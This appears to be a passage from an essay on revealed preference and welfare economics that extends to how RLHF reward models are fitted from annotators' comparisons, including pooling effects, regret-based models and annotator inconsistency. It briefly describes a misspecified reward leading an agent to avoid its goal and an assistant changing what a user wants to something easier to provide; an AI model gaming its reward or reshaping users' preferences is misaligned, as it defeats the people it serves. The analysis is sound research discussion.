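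No single ranking of the three options fits all these choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that in such cases X ranks strictly above Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available.

| Pair | What Priya does | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap fund and expensive fund | Never takes the expensive fund when the cheap one is available | Cheap fund above expensive fund |
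| Cheap fund and nothing | Takes either, depending on the tick | None |
| Expensive fund and nothing | Takes either, depending on the tick | None |

The employer can conclude that she should drop the expensive fund, but she still doesn't know where to put the tick, which is what she wanted to find out.

The rule never produces a cycle if the person chooses something from every menu. Suppose it ranked X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. Offered all three, she could not choose X because Z is available, Y because X is, or Z because Y is, so she would have nothing left to choose. The woman whose lunch choices formed a cycle took the burrito over the pasta, the pasta over the sushi, and the sushi over the burrito. If she takes the burrito when offered all three, the rule still ranks the burrito above the pasta and the pasta above the sushi. It does not rank the sushi above the burrito, because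 she has now taken the burrito with the sushi available. The burrito and the sushi are therefore unranked, so the ranking has no cycle but is not transitive.

Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other criterion can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice. If Priya ever chose Y when X was available, ranking X above Y implies that she chose wrongly that time. For a person who picks one option from every menu and satisfies the weak axiom, their criterion gives the same ranking as ordinary revealed preference.

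An economist who leaves pairs unranked where choices conflict avoids taking sides, but she can still go wrong where choices agree. If Sam mistakes wasabi for avocado every time, the rule ranks a spoonful of wasabi above no wasabi. Occasional slips can also remove correct rankings, and she loses more of them the longer she watches. If Priya accidentally ticks the expensive fund on one form in 100, on average, an economist who watches her fill in 100 forms has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one slip, which is enough to remove the only ranking in the table.

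Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their rule leaves gaps, and say that it can be refined in a principled way. One obvious refinement is to ignore a choice when there is independent reason to distrust it, for example because Priya's form was in a language she can't read. Economists disagree about how far to take this.

### Repairing choices

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences. Suppose a gambler has just seen a fair coin land heads five times. She can have £11 if the next toss is heads or £10 if it is tails, and she picks tails. If she cares only about money, she must think tails is more likely than heads, which is false. An economist can therefore set this choice aside and still conclude that she wants more money. He has to assume that she doesn't like tails for its own sake, but few people would dispute that. In Priya's case,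 no assumption is as safe, because nobody knows how much she ought to save.

Rubinstein and Salant would model how a person decides. In one of their examples, someone receives the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and picks candidate A. She ignores what is in the files and always takes the one on top, but an observer might conclude that she prefers A. An observer who also recorded the order of the pile could find out how she chooses.

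The same information changes what one can infer from the choice of someone who goes down a list and takes the first option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If she takes the third of ten flats, the first two were not good enough and the third was. She may never have looked at the other seven, so her choice doesn't show that she prefers the third flat to those. Perhaps Priya similarly leaves the tick alone unless something on the form is plainly better. Her switch away from the expensive fund would then be good evidence of a preference, but leaving the tick on "nothing" would be hardly any evidence of one. This agrees with Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, but an economist who accepts the model can keep the ranking after a slip. However, more than one model of how Priya decides will usually fit what she does.

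Rubinstein and Salant also point out that welfare judgements sometimes concern outcomes no individual can choose. Suppose two friends, unable to contact each other, each pick a café. Both prefer meeting at the good café to meeting at the bad one, and prefer either to missing each other. If both go to the bad café, they would both be better off at the good one. Neither friend's choices reveal this because, like Hausman's voters, neither can bring about the better outcome alone.

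In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to repairing choices, a practice they call preference purification. Economists usually do this by treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes, then trying to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this assumes every human being contains a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. Psychologists can study the shell, including the tendency to leave pre-ticked boxes ticked, but nobody has observed the agent. Economists who rely on it take its rationality for granted without explaining how it thinks.

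With perfect attention and unlimited skill at arithmetic, Priya could work out what each plan would pay her at 70. She would still have to decide how much a holiday at 35 matters compared with comfort at 70. If her answer changed with the wording of the form, she would not have made an error of reasoning, and there might be no purified preference to reconstruct.

Hausman defended purification against several of these criticisms. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied in *On the Econ within*, acknowledging that he does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked. Others have replied that purification does not require an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* supports this by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, the economist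 compares Priya's attitudes with a standard of coherence and does not need to assume that a better reasoner is hidden inside her.

That answers the charge of inventing an inner agent, but the employer still doesn't know which option to tick by default. Priya would be coherent whether she always saved, regardless of how the form looked, or never saved. To choose between these possibilities, the employer would need other evidence, such as whether Priya is pleased or annoyed when she discovers she has been saving for a year.

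Bernheim continues to rely on choices for a reason similar to the critics' complaint. He argues in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that reconstructing people's objectives may require assumptions that nobody can verify. He thinks measuring well-being directly has serious conceptual difficulties too. The critics of purification would rather policymakers made it easier for people to choose. The employer could send out forms with no option already ticked and require an answer, though the order of the options might then influence Priya instead.

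### Helping people make up their minds

If Priya has no settled view about saving, the employer could help her form one. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed something similar for environmental policy in 1993. Economists had long valued things such as clean air and wetlands by asking people what they would pay for them in an imaginary market. Slovic doubts that people bring stable preferences to such a survey. He and his colleagues wanted survey designers to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects".

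They recommended multi-attribute utility theory, in which people score options on each thing they care about, decide how much weight each of those things should have, and combine the results. Suppose a resident compares two plans for a marsh. (The scores are invented.)

| Plan | Birds | Flood protection | Total if both count equally | Total if floods count for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore reed beds | 80 | 30 | 55 | 50 |
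| Build up the banks | 40 | 60 | 50 | 52 |

The reed beds score higher if she gives birds more than three sevenths of the weight. She may not have known that before, and she can now consider that one trade-off instead of making up a price for a marsh. Other residents can see her weights and dispute them, which they could not do with a £40 figure she wrote on a survey.

The method also gives the architects a lot of influence. They choose which attributes go on the list, and a resident who never sees "quiet" on it may give quiet no weight. Slovic describes a related worry of the philosopher Douglas MacLean, that a doctor who explains the options to a patient may be helping to create the patient's preference. MacLean thinks doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offers no simple guidelines. Even if the method works well, the resident's final weights are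 not evidence of what she wanted before it began.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Chatbot developers also use choices to decide what would serve people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same question and click on the one they think is better. The developers use the clicks to fit a reward model, a program that scores any answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

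The fitting normally uses the logit rule, with scores in place of utilities. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. The reward model starts with arbitrary scores. For each comparison, the rule turns the gap between the two scores into a probability for the annotator's click, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If answer A scores 1 and answer B scores 0.5, the rule gives A a 62 per cent chance. The penalty is then 0.47 if the annotator clicks on A and 0.97 if she clicks on B. A computer adjusts the scores to make the total penalty over all comparisons as small as possible. If seven clicks in ten are for A, the total is smallest when A scores 0.85 more than B.

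The fitted model gives every answer a number, so it ranks every pair of answers and its rankings never form a cycle, whatever the annotators think. Some data sets let annotators report no preference, and the procedure then counts the comparison as half a click for each answer. An annotator who finds two answers equally good therefore contributes the same data as one who, like Nadia with her two jobs, cannot rank them.

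The usual method also fits one set of scores to everybody, so it cannot distinguish disagreement between people from individual hesitation. A group of ten in which seven always prefer A and three always prefer B gets the same scores as a group in which each person picks A 70 per cent of the time.

| | Seven firm for A, three firm for B | Ten people who waver |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks for A | 70% | 70% |
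| Fitted gap in scores | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Change their answer when asked again | 0% | 42% |

If each annotator judges the pair once, the two groups produce the same data, and adding more annotators will not help. Asking the same people twice would distinguish the groups. The difference also matters to users, because a chatbot that learned who likes B could please all ten people in the first group but would have nothing to learn about individuals in the second.

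Pooling can even reverse a majority. Suppose six annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and four rank them B, C, A. If everyone judges every pair, A beats B by six to four. But B wins 14 of its 20 comparisons overall and A wins only 12, so the fitted model scores B higher and predicts that 58 per cent of people will choose it over A. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that this kind of pooling amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by their total number of wins. The result can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data, and in this example A would have come first without C.

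### What a click is about

The logit rule relates choices to scores, but researchers still have to decide what the scores measure. They have usually assumed that people comparing clips of a robot or a game character favour the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues think people instead judge how good the robot's or character's actions are.

Suppose a character in a maze loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the exit. Two clips each show two steps, starting five steps from the exit. The character walks towards the exit in the first clip and away from it in the second. Both clips total −2, so if people choose by total points, as is usually assumed, they would pick each clip half the time. But nearly everyone would surely prefer the first.

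Knox and colleagues explain this by regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible play. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = value of the starting position − (rewards in the clip + value of the final position).

The value of a position is the total that the best play from there would earn, so it is −5 at the start of both clips. The first clip ends three steps from the exit, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second clip ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The logit rule applied to regret predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

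The wrong assumption can lead to very bad behaviour. If the character gained 1 point per step instead of losing 1, the sums for two clips of equal length would rise by the same amount, so the predicted clicks would not change. But the character would then stay away from the exit for as long as it could. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret would rule out such mix-ups, but unlimited comparisons based on sums might not.

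Knox and colleagues also collected comparisons from people online, using a game in which a delivery vehicle gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted these comparisons better than summed rewards did, and the rewards inferred from it tended to produce better driving. But the game was simple, and the outcome of each move was certain. The regret model also assumes, as they say, that people recognise good play. An annotator who overlooks a trap in a maze will prefer the clip that leads into it.

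It is harder to tell what people are judging when they click on a chatbot's answer. Developers generally treat a whole answer as a single step, and the data don't include what happens after the user reads it. An annotator who prefers one piece of legal advice to another may be judging how pleasant the advice is to read or how the case would turn out.

### Rating the same answer twice

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large set of comparisons and the reward models fitted to them, calls human preferences "often intransitive and context-dependent" but keeps the logit model as a smooth approximation. Its method combines human annotators with language models. Where the raw judgements form a cycle that conflicts with a trusted reward model, the comparisons responsible are corrected or given less weight. The paper reports 93 per cent agreement on objective questions and 84 per cent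 on subjective ones, up from 81 and 76 per cent with human annotators alone. But some of this consistency comes from removing inconsistencies by hand. Correcting a cycle improves the data if the annotator made a mistake, but if the cycle arose because she was weighing several goals, as Krantz expected, the correction gives her a ranking she never had.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether there were preferences in such data at all. They studied two data sets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people rate chatbot answers or the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. They compared the ratings one person gave to two identical or very similar items, and counted them as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. By that measure, 20 per cent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

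One PRISM annotator saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, a term from opinion research for an answer with no opinion behind it. They found 44 inconsistent pairs in which the two items were identical, and classified 57 per cent of them as non-attitudes and 32 per cent as preferences constructed on the spot, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

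These percentages describe only the inconsistent pairs, and the classification depends partly on the items' content. Ghafouri and colleagues reserve "non-attitude" for items that give people no plausible basis for a preference, so we would expect inconsistent ratings of bland greetings to fall in that category, as all of them did. Rating is also a different task from choosing, and someone who uses a 100-point scale carelessly might still pick the same one of two answers every time.

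Wording also affected the ratings. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in more technical language. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17 per cent of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Random errors would largely cancel out in an average, but these may not, because annotators who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. A developer's decision about which annotators to trust can therefore change which requests a chatbot refuses.

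The consistent annotators were not necessarily right. If someone rates every request between 90 and 100, her ratings can never differ by 15 points, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from how the scale works. She may be following a simple rule, like the man who always splits his money between apples and pears. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

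Defenders of the usual method could give each annotator a separate error rate or add other noise terms. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that different kinds of inconsistency need different treatment. If someone picks A in three quarters of contexts because she weighs real considerations differently each time, it can be reasonable to train on her answers as a weak preference for A. If she has no opinion, modelling the noise cannot recover one. And if her answers depend on the wording or the order of presentation, the reward model may learn that dependence.

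Asking annotators the same question twice would not catch every problem. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and each could apply her own meaning with perfect consistency. People can also share a bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists two common ones, seeing longer answers as more helpful and preferring fluent answers even when they are wrong. An annotator who makes the second mistake every time will pass any consistency test, so someone has to check the facts to detect it.

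### Predicting the route

Systems can still learn a great deal from behaviour. Barnes and colleagues inferred travellers' preferences between routes from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. The preferences reflected trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on them improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24 per cent.

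Routes suit this method because researchers can check a prediction against the next trip. In an earlier study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, Ziebart and colleagues correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the paths they had held back for testing. Rawat and Rust say a similar study in Shanghai succeeded because a turn on a road network leads to a known street, and because the researchers only wanted to match the trips drivers actually made, not predict how drivers would respond to a change. Errors in the rewards that never affect the route don't make such predictions less accurate.

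Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car whose rewards were learned from city traffic may fail in the countryside if the learning system has mistaken features of the city for drivers' preferences. They also cite successes under new conditions, including economic models fitted to the control group of a field experiment that accurately predicted how the treated group would behave. So inferring preferences from behaviour can work beyond the original data if the method's assumptions are about right.

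Finding out what drivers value is harder still, because no later trip reveals it. Suppose thousands of people take the ring road instead of driving through the centre. Some may hate traffic jams, and others may want the centre to be quiet. A navigation app can recommend the ring road to all of them. But a council considering closing the centre to cars needs to know which group is larger, and it can't learn that from those trips.

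### Serving a role instead of a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should stop treating preferences as the target. For a general-purpose chatbot, they propose the ideal of a good assistant, with standards that everyone affected helps negotiate. They would keep numerical rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to make trade-offs.

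Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) already relies to some extent on choices that express judgments rather than preferences. An annotator who decides which answer follows the instructions better is applying a standard, not reporting which answer she would enjoy, so her choice is evidence of what the standard requires. If seven in ten annotators pick answer A over answer B, the other three may have misunderstood the instructions, which would be a poor reason to give some users B.

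Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling how people choose in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. Nadia would first evaluate the laboratory and the school separately for her work and for her family. She would then try to combine the two evaluations, and might fail, in which case the model leaves the jobs unranked. Finally she would decide, using a procedure that can work even without a ranking. A good assistant would help her find out more about both jobs and would not pretend to know which is better. It would also avoid changing what she wants to something easier to provide, which is a risk for any system that tries to satisfy preferences it can influence.

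The proposal shifts some of the difficulties but does not remove them. Developers would have to learn the standards from people's judgements, like the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found so unstable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences to help. They also say it is unclear how to build incomplete preferences into AI systems at scale, and that they have no decisive argument for any of their theses.

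A defender of the preference-based approach could add that standards are preferences too, since people can prefer that assistants behave in certain ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that whether preferences capture these standards depends on what developers ask. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up those answers measures enjoyment but not whether the copying is fair to the writers. They suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, and that judgements of harm might come mainly from the people most at risk. Somebody then has to decide who is most at risk, which is often part of the dispute.

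Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, go further and try to explain behaviour without assuming any preferences. On their theory, a person acts by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text, in effect asking how someone like her behaves in circumstances like these. Norms are patterns of behaviour that other people enforce with penalties ranging from disapproval to prison, and a person's preferences result from this process instead of causing it. The theory easily explains the dinner guest who leaves the last apple and the man who shops as his father did. Their own example is the Hadza of Tanzania, whose bow makers produce effective bows without knowing some of the trade-offs in the design, and often justify a choice by saying that it is the Hadza way.

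Leibo and colleagues criticise revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning for assuming that rewards stay fixed. If someone listens to rock one year and electronic music the next, her tastes have changed, and a fixed reward function cannot represent that. The criticism is fair for the simplest models, but an economist can let the reward depend on a person's age or on what she has already heard. He then has more to estimate from the same choices.

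They also argue that their theory is simpler, because it needs one mechanism where rational choice theory needs both a drive to maximise and a utility function for every situation. But that mechanism contains everything a person has absorbed from her culture, which is at least as much to specify as a utility function. The theory is also hard to test by watching what people do, because it can reproduce whatever rational choice theory explains and much that rational choice theory doesn't.

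The theory has a more serious limit as a guide to what AI systems should aim at, because it explains how norms arise but not which ones are good. Leibo and colleagues accept that norms need not be fair or efficient. They note that a language model trained only on texts and social data from 1950 would learn very different gender norms from one trained on data from 2025. Developers would need a reason from outside the theory to prefer the later norms.
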